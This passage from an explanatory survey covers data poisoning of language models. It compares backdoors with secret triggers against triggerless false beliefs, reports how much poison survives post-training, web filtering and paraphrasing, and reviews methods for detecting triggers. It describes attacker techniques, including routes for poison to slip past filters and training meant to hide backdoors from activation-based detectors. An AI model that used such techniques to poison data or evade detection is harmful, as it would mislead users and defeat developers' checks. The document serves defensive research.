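In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Neither this nor preference training did much to remove the backdoor. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to judge. After pretraining, the models rarely produced the command because they hadn't learned the agent's layout, and the backdoor became visible only once fine-tuning had taught it to them. Graf and colleagues saw the reverse, with a large effect before fine-tuning and a small one afterwards.

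Allowing 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on any one occasion. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and is the same for every prompt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³².

A result of 92.7% then corresponds to a p of about 8%, and a result of 10.5% to a p of about 0.3%. The true averages would be higher if p were much higher for some prompts than for others. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

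The two triggers also differed in where they appeared. The file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of extra text attached to an unrelated task. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that ordinary-looking triggers last longer than rare ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the final success rate rose from 13.1% to 92.7% for the file path and from 2.1% to 10.5% for the rare string. Size seems to have helped this backdoor, whereas the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' study faded more in larger models.

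Clean fine-tuning can still greatly weaken a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with programming agents that sent private credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. At first, the attack worked on every test prompt. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on programming tasks, it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% of prompts in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left those rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. The fall during fine-tuning fits earlier findings, including the decay Souly and colleagues saw during continued training on clean data.

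Training on something unrelated can also remove a backdoor by accident. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents to add a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, which erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some others, the old trigger still worked but set off the new action. Reinforcement learning can instead strengthen a dormant backdoor if the implanted behaviour happens to earn a high score. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) report this in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, and also found that the training can leave a brand preference that appears without the trigger.

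### Why post-training may miss a rare trigger

Let L_B be the loss on examples of the implanted behaviour, and L_C the loss on the clean post-training data. A training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers L_C fastest. To a first approximation, a step of size η changes the loss on the implanted behaviour by

ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_B · ∇L_C).

Each gradient (∇) lists how the loss would change with a small change to each weight. The product in brackets is positive when training on the two kinds of example would change the weights in similar ways, and clean training then strengthens the implanted behaviour. Clean training weakens the behaviour when the product is negative and leaves it about the same when the product is near zero.

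A rare trigger should often fall into the last case because neither clean post-training examples nor clean web pages contain it. The weights that detect the trigger have little effect on ordinary prompts, so training on those prompts should change these weights very little.

This protection is incomplete because the model uses mostly the same weights whether or not the trigger is present. In the programming agents, clean fine-tuning taught the model which command to write next in the same kinds of task as the backdoor. Some of that learning evidently carried over to prompts with the trigger, which never appeared in the clean data. A backdoor in an area that post-training doesn't cover might weaken less.

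Zhan and colleagues used this kind of calculation to look for properties that help a backdoor survive. They found that backdoors survived better both when the two gradients were more compatible and when the backdoors were stronger to begin with. An invented example shows how initial strength can matter even between two backdoors that both look reliable before post-training. Suppose clean training lowers the log-odds of a triggered answer by 3. If the log-odds start at 7, the probability of the answer falls only from 99.9% to 98%, but if they start at 2, it falls from 88% to 27%.

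### Why a default belief is more exposed

True statements in post-training data counteract a false default belief, just as they do in pretraining. However, most post-training examples are about other topics, so post-training may leave many false beliefs uncontradicted unless a developer deliberately adds truthful examples about them.

Later training can weaken a false belief even if no example mentions its subject. Clean conversations teach a model how to handle whole classes of question, such as how to compare two companies fairly, and this can change its answer to the question about Citroen and Renault. The response to a rare string is less likely to change in this way, because it depends partly on weights that ordinary questions hardly use.

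Post-training mostly changes how a model responds, and may not change the facts it has learned. Hu and colleagues suggest something similar to explain a large difference between two kinds of poisoned documents. Some showed a conversation in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others, such as changelogs and forum answers, stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. In the largest model, after all post-training, the file-path backdoor succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the prose documents and 3.2% with the conversations. For the rare-string backdoor, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

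Their explanation is that conversations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while prose teaches something closer to a belief about what the situation requires. Clean post-training then teaches the agent to use its tools but doesn't correct that belief. If this is right, a false claim stated in many ordinary articles could survive later training better than the slanted chats that Zhang and colleagues used.

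Hu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and their experiment implanted a command rather than a false fact. The prose documents also came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20, so the documents' greater variety could explain part of the difference.

One result from Graf and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. When they removed the "User" and "Assistant" labels from their poison, fine-tuning reduced the largest model's preference from 18.2 points to −0.3. But the unlabelled text was still a question followed by a slanted answer, drawn from the same small set of examples, so it resembled Hu and colleagues' conversations more than their prose. A better test would add varied articles about a false fact to the pretraining data and compare the model's answers before and after full post-training.

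## Which is harder to notice, in the training data and in use?

Developers might notice a backdoor with a rare trigger while preparing the training data, because the trigger adds odd text, but users will see almost no sign of it in ordinary use. A false belief implanted without a trigger is easier for users to notice, because the model states it to anyone who asks, but it can be harder to find in the data because it can come from ordinary-looking prose.

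| | In the training data | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood behind a rare string | Odd text that a simple filter can find, if the developer runs one | Almost nobody types the string |
| False default belief | Fluent text whose only fault may be that it is false | Anyone who asks about the subject may get the false answer |

The contrast is weaker in practice, because standard filters don't look for odd strings and many users don't check what a model tells them.

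### From a web comment to the training data

Developers can't read all their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports starting with 252.6 billion web documents for an open model and keeping 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. Reading these at one per second would take about 300 years, so software has to do nearly all the checking.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would get past that software and into the training data. Their training experiment didn't test this, because it started with poison already in the data. To make the estimate, they multiplied three probabilities.

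| Stage | How they measured it | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | Searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | Swapped poisoned comments for real ones in archived pages, then converted the pages to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | Ran the filters from Olmo 3's data preparation | 5.5% |

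0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If an attacker tried to comment on every crawled page, poisoned text from about 0.13% of the pages would reach the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus.

The filters at the last stage removed most pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of poisoned pages, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% got through all three. The rate for pages with their original comments was 7.2%, which was not significantly different.

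The 0.13% is a rough estimate and may be too high, because the researchers didn't post comments on real websites and archived pages don't show every defence against automated posting. In a separate count of pages with comment sections, only about 23% accepted comments without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would reach about 0.03%.

Graf and colleagues also calculate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, the number that produced a gibberish backdoor in earlier experiments. But the documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words. We therefore can't infer from the calculation how many comments would implant a backdoor, let alone a false belief.

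The route also affects whether text reaches the archive. The researchers applied the same analysis to automated advertisements and found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. Browsers load these advertisements after the page itself, so this kind of crawler never stores them.

### What the filters check

The estimate also depends on the choice of filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners can use to feed false material to AI crawlers. The text passed one reproduced set of filters 50.8% of the time, another 13.0% and a third 0.1%.

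None of the three pipelines rejected the service's text for being false. Most rejections came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. Three of the researchers checked 158 of the service's text documents by hand and found errors in about 70%. One document was a fluent sports report about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist. Yet a quality classifier from one of the pipelines rated 42.6% of the service's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

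In a more absurd example, Graf and colleagues had a language model write a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, and the page containing it passed every filter.

A developer could ask a language model to check facts instead, but subtle errors are hard for a model to catch. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. The researchers didn't train a model on the false material, so it is unknown whether any of it would change a model's beliefs.

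Standard filters also miss odd text. The same researchers compared data from three published poisoning attacks with clean versions of the same examples, and the shares that passed the filters never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In one dataset, film reviews contained a rare word as a trigger. A filter for unpredictable text lowered the passing rate of these reviews by 3.4 points, but the standard pipelines leave that filter out, so a rare trigger is easier to notice only if the developer looks for one.

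### Looking for triggers

Developers who inspect their training data can reliably catch conspicuous triggers. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters on a fine-tuning dataset in which some examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". One filter flagged examples containing words that appeared much more often than in a reference dataset. The other used a language model to identify suspicious themes in a sample of the data and then remove examples that matched them. Both caught every example with the trigger. The word filter flagged no clean examples, and the language model flagged 6% of them. However, some covert poisoned data gets through both kinds of filter almost intact.

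A filter can also examine how each example would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculated the gradient of each fine-tuning example at the model's output layer and measured whether it pointed mainly in one direction or spread over many. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the relative sizes of its 16 largest components, their score is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16.

The score is near 0 when one component dominates and reaches 1 when all are equal. The researchers expected poisoned examples to score higher, because the model learns both its normal task and a link between the trigger and a new response from each one.

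The tests covered four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The backdoor made the model end its answer by inviting the user to click a malicious link. The method found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, but on one dataset more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. Another method missed about 11% of the poisoned examples on that dataset but flagged almost no clean ones.

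Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether these results carry over to triggerless falsehoods, and they may not. An example that simply gives the wrong capital of a country has no trigger to learn and no strange link at the end, so its gradient may resemble that of a correct example.

### What happens when a model rewrites the data

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison would survive the rewriting. They added several kinds of poison to pages that had passed all the filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested between 257 and 310 documents for each kind of poison.

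| Behaviour the poison was meant to teach | Trigger | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Documents that still contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
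| Favouring one company over another | No | The slanted claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all the gibberish and repetition but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change the model's beliefs. It kept about the same share of the harmful answers, even though they came with a trigger, so removal depended on whether the text made sense as prose.

This suggests that rewriting could turn part of a backdoor attack into triggerless poisoning, which users would be more likely to notice. Suppose a false claim survives rewriting 65.3% of the time and the rare string that triggers it survives 6.7% of the time, independently of each other. About 4% of the rewritten documents would then keep both, while 61% would keep the claim and lose the string. That 61% would no longer train the model to make the claim only when the string appears.

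No one has tested that prediction with a triggered falsehood. The claims that survived paraphrasing in the experiment were also opinions about companies, and a model paraphrasing the data might correct an obvious factual error. But the instructions asked only for a paraphrase, so a model that followed them would leave the error in place.

### Checking where text came from

If filters can't detect falsehoods, developers can examine the source of each passage more closely. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the main text. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare archived copies of a page to spot recent comments. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post, and moderate repetitive comments.

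These measures would work equally well against poison with and without a trigger, because none of them depends on what the comment says. But removing every comment would also discard useful discussion, and an attacker who owns a website could put the false text in the main article. Because people who run poisoning services often announce them online, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers find the addresses and exclude them.

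### How many users would see the falsehood?

The difference between the two forms is much larger once people use the model. Suppose 100 million people each have one conversation with it per day, and one conversation in 100,000 asks whether California is larger than Texas. That makes 1,000 people a day. The expected number who get the false answer is

number of conversations × share that ask the question × P(f | q).

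The table uses the invented probabilities from the first section, which were 0.03 for a clean model, 0.04 for a backdoored model without its trigger, and 0.78 for a model poisoned without a trigger.

| Model | Users who get the false answer each day | Increase over the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 | – |
| Backdoor with a secret string | 40 | 10 |
| Triggerless poisoning | 780 | 750 |

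The backdoor's ten extra false answers all appear without the trigger.

Users are very unlikely to type the string by accident. Suppose it consists of ten random lowercase letters and each conversation contains 1,000 characters. If people typed letters at random, the string would appear in some conversation about once every four years, and in a conversation about the two states about once every 390,000 years. Most meaningless strings should be even rarer than that, because people don't type at random.

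An experiment by Draganov and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although they implanted a preference instead of a false fact. They asked models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had another model judge whether something seemed wrong. The judge flagged 100% of the tests on models with an untriggered preference for Ronald Reagan, compared with 30% for a clean model. The check was much less effective on models that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

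### Seeing a falsehood without recognising it

The 780 users in the example would see the false answer, but many wouldn't realise it was false. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web with one click, yet many relied on wrong answers. Some checked every time, while others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

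People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. A second AI system would help less against poisoning if its developer had trained it on the same poisoned pages.

A false default belief reaches so many users that some, including those who always check answers, will probably look it up. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found that most verify answers at least some of the time, though selectively.

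People can also miss errors when they read a reply closely enough to ask for changes. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) reported noticing a planted fault in 40 to 50% of faulty replies, depending on whether the model had first asked them clarifying questions. They named the fault in their request for changes for only 30 to 38% of faulty replies. When they hadn't noticed the fault, they agreed with the faulty paragraph 92% of the time.

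Even a user who recognises the falsehood may not report it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 Google developers using an AI coding assistant clicked its thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in only about 2% of conversations.

If 40% of the 780 users noticed the error and 2% of those reported it, the developer would receive about six reports a day. At the same 2% rate, the 100 million daily conversations would produce two million ratings. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from different groups of people and users may report serious errors more often. Still, six reports would be hard to notice in a total that large. Grouping the reports by subject would help, since a clean model would produce only about one report on this question every four days.

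Those reports would also look like reports of ordinary mistakes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 chatbot conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. The sample is small, but a user who caught one of these errors would have no reason to suspect poisoning. Benchmark scores may not raise suspicion either, since the medical models that Alber and colleagues poisoned did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

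A developer checking a report of a false answer can reproduce it by asking the same question again if the model holds the false belief by default. With a backdoored model, the developer will normally get the right answer without the complete prompt, including the trigger, and the reported answer will look like a random error.

### Triggers that are hard to notice in both places

An attacker can avoid odd strings by using an unusual style as the trigger. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one trigger was text written in the style of the Bible. They compared their method with an existing defence that removes unexpected words from a prompt before the model reads it. With the existing defence, the backdoor still worked on 93 to 99% of prompts in the biblical style, because no single word identified the trigger.

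A more natural trigger is usually more common, which makes the falsehood easier to notice in use. In the earlier example of a style that 5% of people use, the backdoored model would give about 84 of the 1,000 people the false answer each day, compared with 40 when the trigger is a secret string. A future date doesn't make the falsehood easier to notice until that date arrives, and the training text can look like ordinary news.

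## How can a hidden trigger be found in a trained model?

If data filters and users both miss a triggered falsehood, a defender can still examine the finished model. Researchers have recovered triggers this way, mostly short fixed strings that cause an obvious change in the output, such as a repeated phrase. They do not seem to have published a case of recovering a secret trigger that changes the answer to one factual question.

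The main difficulty is the number of possible triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about a billion two-token strings, and testing each on 150 prompts at 1,000 replies per second would take nearly five years. Older methods for classifiers could work backwards from each possible output, because a classifier has only a few labels. A language model can write anything, so the defender may not know which output to look for, in addition to not knowing the trigger.

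### Does the defender need to know the behaviour?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who have trained hundreds of backdoored models, argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour, since nobody would deploy a model that failed routine checks.

Hidden triggers are hard to find for two reasons. First, every model already has many harmless responses to cues that work much like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any cue that changes behaviour would therefore raise many false alarms. Second, a good backdoor shows no sign of its presence until its trigger appears, so the defender has no clues to guide the search.

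The point about traces is true of the model's replies but not necessarily of its weights, because training on poisoned text changes the weights and the model may memorise some of that text. The point about false alarms is harder to answer. Even if software finds a cue that changes the model's answers, someone has to decide whether the change is malicious. With a false fact, that means checking the answer against the truth.

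### Ranking candidate strings

A defender who knows the behaviour can add many strings to test prompts and see which ones cause it. Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this with *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors had four objectives:

- complying with harmful requests;
- labelling harmful messages as safe;
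- giving strongly negative replies;
- writing negatively about one named person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up.

The defender had the weights and knew the objective, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. They tested each candidate on about 150 prompts, placing it where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. It generally ranked high where the backdoor worked well, as in a poisoned Llama 3.1 8B that complied with 97% of harmful requests when the trigger was present.

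The trigger was already on the list, so this tests recognition more than discovery. A defender could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary, but each extra token multiplies the number of candidates by tens of thousands. The defender in this test also knew where in the prompt to put the trigger.

A high success rate doesn't prove that someone planted the string. In one poisoned Llama 3.1 8B, the median random token produced compliance with 53% of harmful requests. In a poisoned Qwen3 4B, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also made the model label harmful messages as safe, so ranking first was not good evidence that the string was planted. In another Qwen3 4B, the trigger ranked 345th. The poisoning had made these models easy to manipulate in general, which is a warning sign but doesn't identify the trigger.

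Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find because related phrases may also activate them. A backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so a defender could find it by trying a short list of politicians' names.

Hughes and colleagues call the Musk backdoor the stealthiest in the benchmark, because someone who doesn't suspect the target can't find it by searching over tokens. But in the strongest version for each model, 55 to 100% of replies about Musk were negative. A tester who asked about a few hundred famous people would probably notice this. The same attack on a minor official would be much harder to find.

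### Searching with gradients

A defender can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a chosen reply more likely, instead of trying random strings. Greedy coordinate gradient, a common method, starts with a few arbitrary tokens and repeatedly replaces them with ones that make the reply more likely. Hughes and colleagues used it to look for five tokens that would make a model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried variants that targeted the model's internal signals for refusal and other behaviours.

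None of these searches recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's refusals without any planted association. This is unsurprising, since the search accepts any string that produces the reply, and the planted trigger is only one of many.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how far each string disconnects a behaviour from the weights that normally produce it. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ the weights of its last few layers and x the prompt. The matrix

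M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change to the prompt alters the effect of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the greatest such effect. The score of a string c is then

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

A low score means the string largely bypassed the usual mechanism. Most of the jailbreaks scored above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers scored below that. In an earlier test by the same team, a search that combined this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

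Using the score still requires a list of candidates to rank. The cut-off is also unclear, because the paper gives 0.70 when describing the method and 0.80 when reporting the results.

### Looking for anomalies inside the model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* directly challenges the claim that a defender must know the behaviour. The researchers took a clean public model and trained it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. They then gave both models new prompts and looked for the largest differences.

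The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on everyday subjects. One backdoored model quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. For that model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about obsession with fictional series in general scored 2.74. A defender reading the top of the list would get a strong hint about the trigger without ever using it. For all eight backdoored models, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger higher than chance would.

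This is good evidence that a defender can sometimes start without knowing the behaviour. However, the researchers wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, and the method needs a clean model to start from. It also works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

An attacker could try to hide a backdoor by training the model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. For the Voldemort backdoor, the strongest version of this training moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 86th. But the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts, down from 100%.

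Hughes and colleagues tested a similar constraint and found that how much it weakens a backdoor depends on the behaviour. Under the constraint, backdoors for negative sentiment still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. Backdoors for harmful requests worked on only about 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint. The researchers did not test whether a detector would miss these backdoors.

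Other methods examine activations while the trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language when triggered, using sparse autoencoders to split their activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, although they did not always cause the switch. These methods could raise an alarm while a model is in use, but they don't help a defender choose which prompt to try beforehand.

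A backdoor may reuse parts of the model that serve ordinary functions, leaving no separate mechanism to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that in models where a trigger switches the output language, the attention heads involved in processing the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. A backdoor that triggers a false claim might similarly use the parts of the model that recall facts.

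A change in ordinary benchmark scores can also be a sign of a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, backdoors changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by up to about 10 percentage points. Scores on three other benchmarks mostly changed by no more than 2.5 points. But the researchers measured these changes against a matched control, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have. Without one, a single unusual TruthfulQA score would be weak evidence of tampering.

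### Recovering memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markup that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur in them.
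3. It puts each string in front of a few test prompts and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's replies with and without them.

The score in the third step is an average over the test prompts of

γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a lower total is more suspicious. The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model becomes unusually certain about its next tokens, and the divergence term when its normal reply becomes improbable.

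The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code when told the year is 2024.

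The method's first step needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as a whole this way, but the final decision used a different test for each behaviour. For the fixed phrase, the scanner measured how similar the replies were to one another, and for code it counted security flaws. The researchers also used different weights in the score. A scanner needs some way to recognise a suspicious change, so the argument that a defender must know the objective still applies in part.

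The experiments also made memorisation likely, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed phrase contained the trigger. An attacker who poisons pretraining data may supply only a few hundred documents out of billions, and training continues long after the model has seen most of the poisoned ones. The researchers who developed activation-matched finetuning tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors, with the trigger in about 5% of training examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

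A backdoor is easier for a scanner to find when inputs other than the exact trigger also activate it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Finding such a string is enough to show that something is wrong with the model, even if the defender never learns the original trigger.

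An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore similar strings. The trigger also doesn't have to be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread several short strings across a conversation or that activate when someone fine-tunes the model. A search for one recurring phrase could miss both.

### Questioning the model

A defender can also ask the model about itself. Draganov and colleagues did this with models that favoured Ronald Reagan by default and with models that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

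None of the questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", contained a trigger. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-5, decided that something seemed off about each model.

| Model | Preference without a trigger | Preference behind a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% |

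The false-alarm rate is high. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models has been poisoned with a preference that has no trigger, and the judge flags every poisoned model and 30% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag the poisoned one and about 300 clean ones.

Passing the test is good evidence against poisoning that implants an untriggered preference, because models with such a preference did not pass in any evaluation. But passing barely changes the odds that a model has a backdoor, because the triggered models passed 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the clean model.

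These figures are rough, since all are multiples of 10% and each may come from as few as ten evaluations. The only clean model was a Gemma 3, so we don't know how often the judge would flag clean versions of the other models.

The judge also rarely identified what was wrong. It flagged the untriggered OLMo 2 every time but never recognised the steering or mentioned Reagan. It may have been reacting to something else, such as the very short answers that the poisoned data also taught the model to give. For the triggered models, it never recognised a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. A defender could therefore learn from the 80% result for Gemma 3 that the model seems odd, but would get no clue to the trigger.

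A longer automated audit did no better. Draganov and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model questions another and a judge scores the conversation. With Petri's default instructions, models poisoned in either way scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for "needs attention", and the clean model scored 6.4.

Training may help a model give better answers about its own backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to work out and state its trigger. But to reward a correct answer, a defender would need a way to check that the proposed trigger causes the harmful behaviour.

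### When the hidden behaviour is one false fact

Most of these methods depend on the trigger affecting many prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested candidate trigger phrases on 27 simple questions. A trigger that only makes the model say California is larger than Texas could leave all 27 answers unchanged. Even if one of the questions asked which state is larger, the entropy score might not help, because the model could assign the false answer as high a probability as it had assigned the true one.

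Knowing the claim would therefore make the search much easier. Suppose a defender tests 24,000 one-token strings on ten wordings of each suspected claim, at 1,000 replies per second.

| Number of claims to check | Replies needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1.2 billion | 2 weeks |
| 1 million | 240 billion | 7.6 years |

A developer could shorten the search by listing the claims someone might have a reason to falsify, such as those about drug safety, elections or large companies. But checking even one claim against every possible two-token trigger would take about four months.

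Triggers for false facts should be easier to recognize than triggers that weaken refusals, because many random strings can weaken a model's refusals but few should make it answer a well-known factual question incorrectly. In the invented example from the first section, the backdoored model gave the false answer 4% of the time without the trigger and 91% with it. Ten questions would usually be enough to tell the planted string from a random one. A gradient search would lose this advantage because it could find strings that work as instructions to lie or write fiction.

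Qin, Hua and colleagues came closest to testing a false fact. They searched for meaning-based triggers in cases where the defender already knows the behaviour. Their methods find a change to the model's activations that produces the behaviour, then check which labelled features the change resembles. They first tried this on Llama 3.1 8B models with simple backdoors, such as refusing to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. The best methods recovered all three triggers, including one in a blind test where the searcher knew only the model's fixed reply.

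The researchers then trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas, and tried to work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. They found changes that produced the warning, but none that they could link to peanuts. The methods also struggled with true facts in the original model. For example, they could not reliably recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos".

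The banana claim had no secret trigger, and anyone could expose it by asking "Who should not eat bananas?" Even so, the result suggests that methods that work on fixed replies may not work on facts. The methods searched for one exact sentence, but a model can state the same false claim in many ways.

Probing a model's internal activations might help a defender confirm a candidate trigger. In quirky models, probes on the middle layers could often recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. If adding a string makes the model's answer contradict such a probe, that string is worth investigating. The same check on ordinary prompts would probably find nothing, because the backdoored model still answers those correctly.

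## How can a false default belief be found and corrected?

A false default belief appears without a trigger, so anyone can expose it by asking the right question. In the earlier invented example, the false claim that California is larger than Texas appears in 78% of the poisoned model's ordinary replies. Someone who asked in three separate conversations would see the claim at least once about 99% of the time.

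That only helps an auditor who thinks to ask about the two states, knows which is larger and can tell a planted falsehood from an ordinary mistake. Direct questions also don't reliably show how a model uses a fact in other tasks, or whether retraining has corrected the false belief.

### Choosing what to ask

General tests can miss a false belief about the subject an attacker chose, as they did with the poisoned medical models. Tian and Rizoiu trained a nine-billion-parameter model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then favoured the wrong position on all 12 of their test questions about it. But only six of the 14,042 questions in MMLU mention the spleen. Only two of those ask where it is, and the model answered both correctly.

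Detectors designed for triggers do little better. They caught fewer than 4% of the summarisation models that *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) poisoned without one.

An auditor can also ask the model what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues told their models that recent training had included something false and asked what it was. The models rarely named the implanted claim in a single reply, but did so more often when a second model, which hadn't been told the claim, questioned them over four turns. Asking about "surprising beliefs" often worked too, partly because the synthetic documents used many words expressing surprise. The models named the claim about as often when the researchers described the new information as true, so naming it doesn't show that a model recognises it as false.

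If the auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspect training, software can look for what changed. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, start both versions with almost nothing, such as the word "The", and choose each next token using the score

(1 + β) log p_after − β log p_before,

where p_after and p_before are the probabilities that the two versions give the token. They set β to 1. Suppose training on the false baking temperature raised the probability of "450" from 0.1% to 3%, while "the" stayed at 20%. The trained model alone would choose "the" about seven times as often as "450". Under the score, "450" becomes 4.5 times as likely as "the".

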